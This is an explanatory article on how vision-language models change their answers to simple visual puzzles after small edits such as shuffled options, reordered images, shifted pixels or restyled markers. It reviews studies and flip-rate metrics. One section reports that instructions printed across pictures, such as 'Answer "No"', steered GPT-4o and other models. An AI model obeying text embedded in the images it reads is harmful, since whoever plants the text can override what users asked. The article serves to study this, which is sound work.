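# Brittleness of Vision-Language Models on Simple Visual Puzzles After Small Changes

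## What is a visual puzzle for an AI model, and what counts as a small change to it?

A vision-language model, sometimes called a multimodal language model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known families. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and the newest models do very well on many of them. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compared six leading models. All of them beat the human score on documents, charts and infographics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached human level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. The models had more room for improvement on puzzles that depend mainly on visual logic.

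A benchmark score normally rests on one version of each question, but a model that answers that version correctly may get it wrong when someone reorders the answer options or shifts the picture by a few pixels. Brittleness covers both this failure and the opposite one, in which the model keeps giving its old answer after someone changes the one detail that matters.

The puzzles need no expertise. In *VisualPuzzles*, Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that a person can answer from the picture, the wording and ordinary common sense. Their 1,168 puzzles each have four options and cover five kinds of reasoning: algorithmic, analogical, deductive, inductive and spatial. Many are still hard, and the median volunteer got 75% right. A test of brittleness can use much easier puzzles. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ask how many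 coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a puzzle only if at least three out of four people solved its original version, and people took a median of one minute on the visual ones.

An even simpler puzzle is enough to explain the rest. A picture shows a circle, a triangle, a star and a square in a row, from left to right. The question is "Which shape is directly left of the star?", and the options are (A) circle, (B) triangle, (C) square and (D) no shape. The correct answer is (B), triangle.

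### From pixels to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes their work as three steps: encode the input as vectors (lists of numbers), reason over the vectors, and decode the result into an answer.

To encode a picture, the software first cuts it into small squares of a fixed size, called patches. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation page for current Claude models, gives 28 × 28. If the row of shapes measures 560 by 140 pixels, Anthropic's rule yields 20 × 5 = 100 patches, and the triangle covers about a dozen of them. Each of these holds only a fragment of the picture, such as a piece of sloping edge, a corner, or plain white.

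A neural network called the visual encoder then turns each patch into a vector and mixes information between patches, so the vector for a piece of edge also carries some information about the shape around it. Some designs then combine these vectors into a smaller number. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, splits an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages over neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 vectors for the language model. Each vector covers an area of 56 × 56 pixels.

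These vectors, or visual tokens, join the text in a single sequence. Text tokens are words or pieces of words, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents one such model, describes the whole arrangement as ordinary language modelling in which some of the tokens happen to be visual. The language model produces its answer one token at a time. Write $v$ for the visual tokens, $x$ for the question with its options, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer. Then

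$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v,x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid v,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

For the row of shapes, the answer may be a single letter, so the product has only one factor, the probability of that letter. The software can pick the most likely of A, B, C and D every time, or it can sample, which means drawing a letter at random according to the probabilities. If B is correct and has a probability of 0.7, a sampled answer will be wrong about three times in ten on the same input.

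A setting known as temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest token. But a hosted model's answers can still vary at temperature zero, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so one person's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces for reasoning models also rejected the temperature setting when Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models for sensitivity to order in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. A changed answer is therefore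 weak evidence by itself, so a careful tester also runs a same-input control, giving the model the identical puzzle several times to see how often its answer changes by chance.

Chance aside, we should still expect changes because the formula above depends on $x$ as a sequence. A person looks at four options as a set, but the model gets them as a list. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) points to two features of the standard design that make an option's position in the list matter. First, each token carries a code for its position. Second, attention, the operation by which tokens draw information from one another, runs one way, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If "triangle" is at B, its tokens can draw on "circle" but not on "square". If "triangle" moves to D, its tokens have new position codes and can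 draw on all three other options.

So the model performs a different calculation when a list is shuffled. Training may bring the two results close together, and in a good model they will usually agree, but the design doesn't guarantee this in the way that addition guarantees 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3. The order of larger parts of the input also affects the calculation. Anthropic advises its customers to put images before text because Claude works best that way, although it still performs well with images elsewhere.

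### Five changes to one puzzle

The table gives the original puzzle and five altered versions of it. A blank cell means that part is unchanged.

| Version | Row of shapes | Question and options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | circle, triangle, star, square | Which shape is directly left of the star? (A) circle (B) triangle (C) square (D) no shape | triangle |
| Options shuffled | | (A) square (B) circle (C) no shape (D) triangle | triangle |
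| Question reworded | | Which shape comes immediately before the star, going from left to right? | triangle |
| Picture shifted | same row, three pixels further right | | triangle |
| Triangle and circle swapped | triangle, circle, star, square | | circle |
| Square and circle swapped | square, triangle, star, circle | | triangle |

Swapping the triangle and the circle is an answer-altering change, meaning a small change that makes a different answer correct. The other four are answer-preserving changes, which leave the correct answer the same.

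When the options are shuffled, the same letter can stand for a different answer. If the correct option, "triangle", moves from B to D and "circle" moves to B, a model that answers B both times has switched from "triangle" to "circle". Paruchuri and colleagues therefore translate each letter back into its option and count a change only when the chosen option changes.

To a person, the shifted picture looks the same. But the grid of patches stays fixed while the shapes move across it, so the encoder receives different pixel values for every patch that contains an edge. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. When asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, the model answered yes, but it answered no after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left.

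The two swaps are the same kind of edit, since each exchanges two shapes in a row of four. One changes the answer to the original question, but neither would change the answer to "Is there a star?" A type of edit therefore can't be labelled harmless for every question, and testers who don't check each item will count correct behaviour as brittleness. Rosenfeld and colleagues had to account for this with rotation, which can change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" but not to "Is there an elephant in the room?", so they sorted their questions by whether rotation could change the answer. Paruchuri and colleagues had the same problem when they shuffled sets of images. In one collection, 52 of the 70 items referred to an image by its place in the series, so shuffling could change the right answer, and they left those items out of their clean results.

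A reliable model keeps its answer under an answer-preserving change and switches to the new correct answer under an answer-altering one. A model that always answers "triangle" would get five of the six versions in the table right and stay consistent under all four answer-preserving changes. Only the swap of triangle and circle would reveal the problem. Because consistency is only half of the test, some testers score an original and its altered version together as a matched pair.

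Two papers measure how models handle both changes that keep the correct answer and changes that alter it. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how far the score drifts when only the caption's wording changes, and how often the true caption outscores one with a wrong object, colour or number, where guessing would give 50%. *PARC* (2025) applies the same division to pictures as well as questions, across 22 models. On average, those models handled reformulations better than changes that altered the expected answer, so a test made up only of shuffles and rewordings would have left out the harder changes.

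### Accuracy, flip rate and all-versions accuracy

Suppose a model answers ten puzzles like the one above, each with its options in three different orders. The numbers in this table are invented, and bold marks a wrong answer.

| Puzzle | Right answer | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | triangle | triangle | triangle | triangle |
| 2 | circle | circle | circle | circle |
| 3 | square | square | square | square |
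| 4 | no shape | no shape | no shape | no shape |
| 5 | triangle | triangle | triangle | triangle |
| 6 | triangle | triangle | triangle | **circle** |
| 7 | square | square | **circle** | square |
| 8 | circle | circle | **square** | **triangle** |
| 9 | triangle | **square** | triangle | **square** |
| 10 | circle | **square** | **square** | **square** |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. In order 1 the model gets eight of the ten puzzles right, so its accuracy on a benchmark that used only this order would be 80%. It scores 70% in order 2 and 60% in order 3, so its average over all thirty answers is 70%.

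The flip rate is the share of puzzles on which a model gives more than one answer across versions that should all get the same one. Puzzles 6, 7, 8 and 9 qualify, so it is 40%. All-versions accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model answers correctly in every version tested. Only puzzles 1 to 5 pass, which makes 50%. In symbols, with $N$ puzzles, $K$ versions of each, $\hat y_{ik}$ for the model's answer to puzzle $i$ in version $k$, and $y_{ik}$ for the right one:

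$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\,|\{\hat y_{i1},\dots,\hat y_{iK}\}|>1\,\big]$$

$$\text{all-versions accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\,\hat y_{ik}=y_{ik}\text{ for every }k\,\big]$$

The 40% and the 50% don't add up to 100% because the model gets puzzle 10 wrong in the same way every time, which doesn't count as a flip. A model that answered "square" to everything would have a perfect flip rate of zero on this table but an accuracy of 20%, so a flip rate means little without an accuracy beside it. The flip rate also makes sense only for answer-preserving changes, while all-versions accuracy can include answer-altering ones if the tester marks each version against its own right answer.

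Adding another order can raise the flip rate but never lower it, because a new answer can add a disagreement but can't remove one. For a similar reason, all-versions accuracy can only fall or stay the same. Counting each changed version separately gives a lower figure. Of the twenty answers in orders 2 and 3, five differ from the answer in order 1, which is 25%, compared with a flip rate of 40%. The gap can be much wider in real data. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered copies of each picture, and on one benchmark about 7% of the copies changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while 36% of the pictures had at least one copy that did. Flip rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same number of versions.

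Kelly and colleagues use an especially strict form of all-versions accuracy. Their puzzles, some with pictures and some in text only, come in families of four versions, and a model has to get every version right on each of four separate runs, sixteen answers in all. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries and 92.4% of families right. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%. Some drop is expected because small error rates compound over sixteen tries. If Astra's errors were independent, it would have gotten only about 70% of families right (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score is far higher, so its errors must be concentrated in a few puzzles that it gets wrong repeatedly.

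### Everyday changes and attacks

A person can make the five versions of the shape puzzle without looking at the model, but an adversarial attack depends on the model. The attacker tries one input after another, or uses the network's weights to calculate which pixels to change, and stops when the answer is wrong. Neural networks have been vulnerable to such attacks since researchers first tested for them. A successful attack proves that some input makes the model fail, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will encounter such an input. A failure after an ordinary reshuffle is better evidence, because people and software reshuffle things all the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues also treat noise, blur and occlusion separately, because these can damage the picture, and a wrong answer may then just mean that the information needed to answer is gone.

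Some tests are borderline cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues also printed short red texts such as *Answer "Yes"* across their pictures, which they call the least benign of their changes. Cheng and colleagues mention earlier work on "adversarial permutations", in which a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right in every order of the answer options tested. Four options have 24 possible orders. Although the name sounds like an attack, the result is all-versions accuracy.

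The choice of variants can also raise a benchmark's failure rates. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Most of the 18 models they then scored came out later, so the variants weren't picked to make those models fail. Still, a random sample of everyday changes would probably give lower failure rates, because it would include puzzles that none of the seven models got wrong.

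## Does the answer change when the same items come in another order?

The answer often changes, though the best models are much steadier than small ones, and some of the changes would have happened without reordering. The broadest evidence comes from Facet-Probe, an audit that Paruchuri and colleagues published in June 2026. They drew their orders at random and fixed them before running any model, so their rates aren't inflated like those of a test that keeps only the variants some model got wrong.

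### How Facet-Probe counts a flip

In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues audited 18 models, six proprietary ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and twelve open-weight ones. They used 12 datasets of 70 to 200 questions each, for more than 400,000 trials in total. Each model answered every question six times, with the answer options in orders sampled from all possible ones. Five options can be ordered in 120 ways, so six samples will miss some cases where the order changes the answer.

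They reordered five kinds of material: answer options, sets of images, passages of evidence, ranked search results, and mixed sequences of text and pictures. Much of this has little to do with visual puzzles, since the evidence passages, the search results, and two of the three datasets with shuffled options are text. The third dataset, MathVision, contains maths problems with pictures. For image sets they used Mantis-Eval, which has three to six images per question, and MedFrameQA, whose medical questions about two to five images are not really simple puzzles.

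When the options are shuffled, Paruchuri and colleagues compare the option a model chose, not the letter beside it. They count a question as flipped if the six answers include more than one option, so a five-to-one split counts the same as a three-to-three split.

### Flip rates for options and images

The table gives flip rates for all six proprietary models and three of the open-weight ones. Lower is steadier.

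| Model | Options (text questions) | Image sets | Mean of all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 15% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 21% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 26% | 31% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 45% | 18% | 39% |
| MedGemma 4B | 57% | 19% | 49% |
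| Average of all 18 | 36% | 24% | 35% |

Averaged over the 18 models, the flip rate is 24% for image sets, 26% for search results, 36% for options, 41% for evidence passages and 50% for mixed sequences. The 50% figure is the least reliable because most of the answers for mixed sequences are whole paragraphs, so another AI model had to judge whether two of them agreed. On a set of short answers that Paruchuri and colleagues could also check directly, the judge's flip rates for the Gemini models were 5 to 11 points too high.

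Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, changing its answer on 13.4% of questions, averaged over the five kinds of reordering. The abstract describes this figure as a share of trials, but under the definition above it is a share of questions. The share of individual answers that differed from the model's usual one must be lower.

The options column leaves out MathVision. Paruchuri and colleagues give flip rates for MathVision only where they test remedies, and only for two models: 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both rates are at least double the same model's rate on text options. Difficulty could explain the gap as well as the pictures could. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 30% of questions from MedXpertQA, a hard medical dataset, when the reordered material was text.

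### How many flips would have happened anyway?

Some flips are chance, so Paruchuri and colleagues ran a same-input control. They sent questions in their original order six times over, at temperature zero, and counted flips in the usual way. They then subtracted:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{flip rate across six orders} - \text{flip rate across six identical repeats}$$

On the 195 usable questions in MedFrameQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a flip rate of 0.10 across orders (about 20 questions) and 0.03 on identical repeats (about 6). Gemini 3 Flash had 0.14 across orders (about 27) and 0.10 on repeats (about 20). Reordering therefore seems to account for seven of Pro's ten percentage points but only four of Flash's fourteen. A rate of 14% on 195 questions has a margin of error of about five points either way, so Flash's difference could easily be due to chance, while Pro's is less likely to be.

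Paruchuri and colleagues present the difference as an estimate of the extra instability that reordering adds. It doesn't show which individual flips reordering caused, since a question that flips under reordering might also have flipped if the same order had been repeated. Some MedFrameQA questions have only two images and therefore two possible orders, so the six calls repeat each order and include some chance flips.

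The control gave similar results on text. With shuffled options on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, order accounted for about 51% to 75% of the flips. With shuffled evidence on MedXpertQA, Pro's flip rate was 20% across orders and 11% on repeats, while Flash's was 21% across orders and 15% on repeats.

All of these results come from two Gemini models. The control was meant to include MathVision, but Paruchuri and colleagues report no verified figure for it, so it is unknown how much of the 29% and 35% is due to chance. Gemini's chance rate can't be assumed for other companies' models either. In a rougher check with three repeats per call, answers to identical input disagreed in about 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for ChatGPT 5.5. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, chance flips on MedFrameQA became nearly as common as flips across orders, so this method could no longer separate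 the two.

### Questions that mention an image's place

The audit excluded questions that refer to an image by its position, which removed 52 of Mantis-Eval's 70 questions but only 5 of MedFrameQA's 200.

That left 18 questions from Mantis-Eval and 195 from MedFrameQA, so the authors base their claims about images on MedFrameQA. They describe the image column as an average that gives each dataset equal weight. If so, one Mantis-Eval question would count for more than ten MedFrameQA questions. But for at least the two Gemini models, the column matches the MedFrameQA results alone to two decimal places.

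One of their analyses was done before the screen, so some of the flips it covered may have been correct behaviour. They sampled flipped questions and asked a judge model to classify what went wrong. In 80% of the Mantis-Eval cases, the judge chose "content rationalization", which roughly means that the tested model used the content to justify whichever answer it gave. They now call this result exploratory and would need a fresh sample to say anything firm about why image order matters.

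### Are better models steadier?

More able models tended to flip less often. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between ability and flip rate was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that the most able model flipped least, the second most able flipped second least, and so on. Flip rate was also lower for the largest Qwen3.5-VL model than for the smallest, with average flip rates over four kinds of reordering of 29% and 57%.

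Paruchuri and colleagues warn against treating the correlation between ability and flip rate as a law. Models from one family share training data and design, so the 18 models are not independent observations. The ability scores also come from the same answers as the flip rates. The two are linked arithmetically too, because an answer can flip on a question with one right option only if at least one of the six answers is wrong. A model that is nearly always right can therefore flip on only a few questions.

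The image results fit the pattern less well. ChatGPT 5.4-mini ranked above all twelve open-weight models in ability, yet it flipped on 31% of image sets, a higher rate than eight of them. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, flipped on 57% of text questions with shuffled options but only 19% of image sets, the same image rate as the 27-billion-parameter version. Without accuracy figures for the image sets, it is hard to rule out that some of the weaker models had low flip rates because they were consistently wrong.

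### Does a model's confidence warn of a flip?

Paruchuri and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated confidence reflects how often its answer flips. They gave seven models the evidence for MedXpertQA questions one passage at a time, asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each passage, and then asked for a final answer. The gap is the model's flip rate minus the risk of error implied by its confidence. For example, a confidence of 0.9 implies a 10% risk of error, so a flip rate of 30% gives a gap of 20 points. All seven models had a positive gap, from 8.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.1 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

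The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Confidence refers to one answer, whereas a flip can occur in any of six, so even a well-calibrated model could show some gap. But this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 points. The evidence here was text, so the result may not apply to confidence about pictures.

### Prompts that try to remove the effect

The main remedy in the audit is a prompt called canonicalize-then-answer. The model first rewrites the evidence in a standard form, and this rewritten version goes in front of the question. These are the flip rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from tests with 50 or 100 questions each:

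| Task | What changed order | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (text) | evidence passages | 30% | 18% |
| MMLU-Pro (text) | options | 10% | 9% |
| CommonsenseQA (text) | options | 6% | 7% |
| MathVision (pictures) | options | 29% | 29% |

Gemini 3 Flash didn't benefit even on MedXpertQA, where its rate rose from 26% to 30%, and it stayed at 35% on MathVision. The authors conclude that the remedy doesn't transfer from text to visual reasoning and suggest that something about visual material may be responsible.

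The remedy's weak effect on the picture task may have nothing to do with pictures. The remedy tidies up evidence, and it worked only on the task where the evidence changed order. It had almost no effect on the three tasks with shuffled options, two of which were text. But those two had so few flips to begin with that there was little to remove, so the data can't show whether the pictures or the shuffled options explain the weak effect. A test with shuffled images, or with hard text questions and shuffled options, would help separate these explanations.

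Other prompts did no better. A short disclaimer about order raised the flip rate by an average of 2 points across five models. Adding a second remedy, in which the model reconciles several passes, undid the gain on MedXpertQA, where Pro's flip rate rose from 18% back to 29%. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised Pro's thinking budget from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000, its flip rate fell from 41% to 28% on the harder MedXpertQA questions but hardly changed on the easier MMLU-Pro.

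The useful policy that needed the fewest calls was to ask each question in two orders and set it aside if the answers differed. On text tasks, this caught between 47% and 80% of the questions whose answers flipped at least once across six orders. Over a broader mix of tasks, accuracy on the 80% of questions that remained was 64.8%, compared with 62.9% for asking once. A majority vote over three orders reached the same accuracy without setting any questions aside, but needed one more call. Changing the model itself has a much larger effect. Cheng and colleagues cut the average flip rate of three small models from about 27% to 2% by altering how the models handle position and then retraining them.

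### Separating a shared bias from scattered noise

Answers could flip because some orders are worse for every question, or because each order helps some questions and hurts others. To tell these apart, Paruchuri and colleagues adapted item response theory, a statistical method from exam scoring. The standard version assigns each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and the chance of a right answer rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

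The adapted version adds two terms for order. One is a shift shared by all questions in a dataset when each appears in, say, its third sampled order. The other is a random shift specific to one question in one order. To focus on stability, the adapted version was fitted to whether each answer matched the AI model's most common answer to that question, right or wrong.

Scattered noise was about 1.7 times as large for image sets as for options, and three times as large for mixed sequences. The 1.7 figure is imprecise because the uncertainty ranges for image sets and options overlap. The shared shift was tiny for both images (0.022) and options (0.003), though it was about eight times as large for images.

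The method can't show whether a model favours the first image or the last. The third sampled order for one question is unrelated to the third for another, so a preference for a position would be spread over both terms. Detecting it requires a test that tracks position directly.

### Favoured letters and favoured places

Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of the option letters from the effect of the options' order in the list. They used V*, a benchmark of 191 picture questions with two or four options, and ran each question with its options in every possible order. When LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old and small open model, had to choose a letter, its answer changed with the order on 83% of the questions. When they instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the words of each option, the rate fell to 54%, and removing the letters from the prompt lowered it to 39%. Average accuracy rose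 only from 40% to 47%, but the share of questions the model got right in every order rose from 7% to 28%.

Random guessing would score about 36% on this mix of questions, so LLaVA was often close to guessing, and a guess can easily change with the order. But models that can do the task also change their answers. On A-OKVQA, a set of everyday picture questions with four options, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 85% but still changed its answer across the 24 orders on 17% of questions. These rates aren't comparable with Facet-Probe's, which come from six orders.

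A model's answer can change even when the correct option stays in the same position. In one V* example, LLaVA correctly named the cartoon character on a clock as Mickey Mouse. When Cheng and colleagues kept that option second and reordered the three wrong ones, the model switched to Bugs Bunny.

A model's preference for certain answer positions can distort what a benchmark appears to measure. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models about 500 film clips, and some questions contained a false detail, such as the wrong shirt colour. The correct answer to those questions was one of two options, which said that either the visual or the audio detail was wrong. When these two options always came last, the open model Qwen3-Omni caught 72.8% of the false visual details. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the options, it caught 43.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary visual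 questions rose from 40.6% to 52.6%. Its overall score barely changed (45.9% and 46.4%), so that score alone would have suggested that order made no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steady on the same visual questions, at 94.0% and 91.9%.

Earlier work also found large effects of image order. Tan, Chu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Order Matters* that reordering the input could move a model from strong performance to random guessing, and that models attended especially to the beginning and end. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) shuffled images on questions where position shouldn't matter and compared each model's best and worst runs in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*. GPT-4o gave conflicting answers on about 25% of the questions, and most of the open models did so on nearly 30%. Some unknown part of that disagreement is chance, because the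 study had no control that repeated the same input.

Tian and colleagues then tested which positions each model favoured. They showed each model a series of images and asked the same question about every one, so they could score each position separately. With ten images, the open model OpenFlamingo got 52% right at the start of the series and 60% at the end. With twenty, it got 37% right at the start, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o did well at both ends and worse in the middle.

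Later models may behave differently. The Debrief's *Study Shows Today's Top AI Models Struggle With Visual Reasoning* describes a comparison of nine models on multi-image questions with shuffled options. The comparison appeared in the April 2026 issue of *Pattern Recognition*, though the models it tested are also old by now. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was the most accurate, at 82.5%, and changed its answers least, while DeepSeek's small Janus models changed theirs most.

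If a question treats two images alike, as in "Are these two books in the same category?", swapping them shouldn't change the answer. Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B. On 153 questions about pairs of books, the swap changed 8% to 9% of answers. On 1,000 yes/no questions about pairs of pictures, it changed 12% for InternVL, 19% for Qwen and 27% for LLaVA. Moving a picture relative to the text can have a larger effect. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) found that putting the picture after the options instead of at the start changed 41% of decisions across seven open models.

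Swapping two images should sometimes change the answer. If two photographs show a scene before and after the camera moved, swapping them reverses the direction of movement. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested this on 300 pairs, keeping the question the same. GPT-5 reversed its answer, as it should have, only 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A fix that made a model ignore image order would reduce that figure to zero.

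*Order Matters* (2026), which shares its title with the paper by Tan and colleagues, is harder to interpret. It tests whether models can put the panels of Chinese comic memes in the right sequence. Gemini scored 71% to 73% when the panels were shuffled and 90% to 95% when they were already in order. But when the panels are already in order, a model can get full marks by copying the order it sees, so the gap doesn't separate sensitivity to order from the difficulty of the puzzle.

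### Moving the objects inside a picture

Researchers have done much less work on rearranging what is in a single picture, and most of it covers small open models. The cleanest experiment, *CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025), placed one simple object in each of the 81 cells of a 9 × 9 grid in turn. With four shapes, six colours and three kinds of surface, that made 5,832 pictures.

LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly 97% of the time overall. Its accuracy was 83% and 90% in the two top corners, but it was right in almost every cell in the lower part of the grid. On whether the surface was matte or glossy, its accuracy ranged from 81% near the centre to 45% towards the corners, which is no better than guessing. Other models had milder weak spots; Molmo 7B, for example, was almost perfect on shape except in the top right corner.

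Rizzoli and colleagues also placed a yellow star and a yellow triangle in every possible pair of cells and asked the models where one was relative to the other. With eight possible answers, the models scored between 24% and 46%. They did worst when the two objects were in the same row or column, so "directly left of", the relation in the row-of-shapes puzzle, was among the hardest. These models date from 2024, and newer ones are far better at these spatial questions.

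In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine photographs in a 3 × 3 grid, gave the model a caption that matched one of them, and asked whether any photograph in the grid matched the caption. They did this for 10,000 captions, putting the matching photograph in each of the nine positions. Depending on the position, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 68% to 76% of the time and LLaVA-v1.6-7B 66% to 78%. Gemma 3n varied less, from 87% to 92%.

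With 10,000 captions per position, differences of that size aren't noise. If Qwen3-VL's accuracy differs by eight points between its best and worst positions, its answer changed for at least 8% of the captions, and for more if some gains and losses cancelled out. The design's weakness is that a matching photograph was always present, so the right answer was always yes. A model that answers yes more readily when something stands out in one corner would look more accurate there.

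Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy varied more with position than that of the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which stayed between 80% and 84%. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the larger models' accuracy generally varied less with position but tended to be lower on average.

Robot-control models can be given a physical version of the same test. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026), a robot answers each question by acting on one of two pictures of possible answers, placed on the left and right of a table. The testers ran every question twice, swapping the pictures the second time. On some of the harder categories, including symmetry and traffic, several models did much better with one layout than with the other. The two layouts alone aren't enough to tell whether the difference comes from a preference for one side, trouble seeing one part of the table, or near-random movement.

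## Does it change when the question is reworded or the picture slightly redrawn?

Rewording the question or slightly redrawing the picture can change a model's answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested five small open models and found that a single small edit to the picture changed between 2% and 16% of answers, depending on the model and the type of edit. Leading models of 2026 look steadier than small ones, but researchers have tested few of them. Most studies also don't measure how often answers change when the same input is repeated, so an unknown share of the changes may be due to chance.

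### Shifts, crops and rotations

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered copies of each picture. They shifted eight sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, wrapping whatever moved off one side around to the other. They cropped or padded another eight by the same amounts, scaled three down to 90% of their original size, rotated two by 30 degrees, and printed a short red text across the last six.

Their main benchmark was NaturalBench, which has 7,600 questions about photographs. It pairs each question with two photographs that have different answers, so a model can't score well by ignoring the picture. They tested the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 of its photographs. In each cell below, the first number is the share of altered copies that changed the model's answer, and the second is the share of photographs with at least one such copy.

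| Change | Copies | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8 | 6% / 17% | 8% / 19% | 7% / 17% |
| Crop or border | 8 | 7% / 17% | 8% / 18% | 7% / 17% |
| Shrinking | 1 | 8% / 8% | 8% / 8% | 6% / 6% |
| Shrinking with a border | 2 | 8% / 9% | 8% / 11% | 8% / 10% |
| Rotation | 2 | 8% / 17% | 8% / 15% | 8% / 16% |
| Printed text | 6 | 9% / 25% | 34% / 92% | 12% / 41% |
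| Any of these | 27 | 7% / 36% | 14% / 93% | 8% / 49% |

If each of the eight shifts had an independent 6% chance of changing Qwen's answer, about 39% of the pictures would be affected. Only 17% were, so the changes must be concentrated in a minority of pictures that are affected repeatedly. By contrast, the two rotations each changed the answer on about 8% of the pictures and together affected 17%, so few pictures were affected by both.

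The effect also depends on the type of question. On SeedBench, a benchmark of general picture questions, shifting the picture changed Qwen's answer at least once for 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

Nearly all of GPT-4o's 93% comes from the texts printed on the pictures, and little from shifted pixels. Printing *Answer "No"* cut accuracy from 73% to 52% on questions whose right answer was yes, and raised it from 81% to 92% where the right answer was no. This suggests that the models were following the text, which is a weakness and a security risk but not a failure of visual perception. No other type of edit affected more than 19% of the pictures for GPT-4o.

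### The same puzzle in another style

Some benchmarks draw markers on a picture to show which spots a question is about. For example, a photograph may have two red circles labelled A and B, and the question is which point is closer to the camera. The markers only show location, so their style shouldn't affect the answer.

Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested whether it does. They started from a small red circle with its label above and made 16 other styles by varying the colour, shape and size of the marker and the position, size and wording of its label. Nine models then answered depth questions like the one above, and questions that asked which point in a second picture matched a marked point in the first. These are some of the depth scores on BLINK, a widely used benchmark of visual perception:

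| Model | Red circle | Square | Larger label text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 89% | 91% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 76% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 85% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 75% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 53% | 55% | 49% |

InternVL3-8B fell from fourth place to eighth with the square marker and rose to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the larger label text. Feng and colleagues chose this example to show how someone could manipulate a ranking, so it isn't typical. The percentages fit a test of 85 questions, which means InternVL3-8B rose to third by getting one more question right. Its fall to eighth is better evidence of brittleness, because it got eleven more questions wrong.

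Feng and colleagues also built much larger sets of both kinds of question. The effects on depth questions were usually smaller in these sets but still present. Llama 4 Scout did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and worse with blue ones. On the matching questions, smaller label text lowered Llama's score by more than ten points. The largest swing in the study was 21 points. Changing the marker's size or the label's position generally affected scores more than changing colour or shape, and no single style was best for every model.

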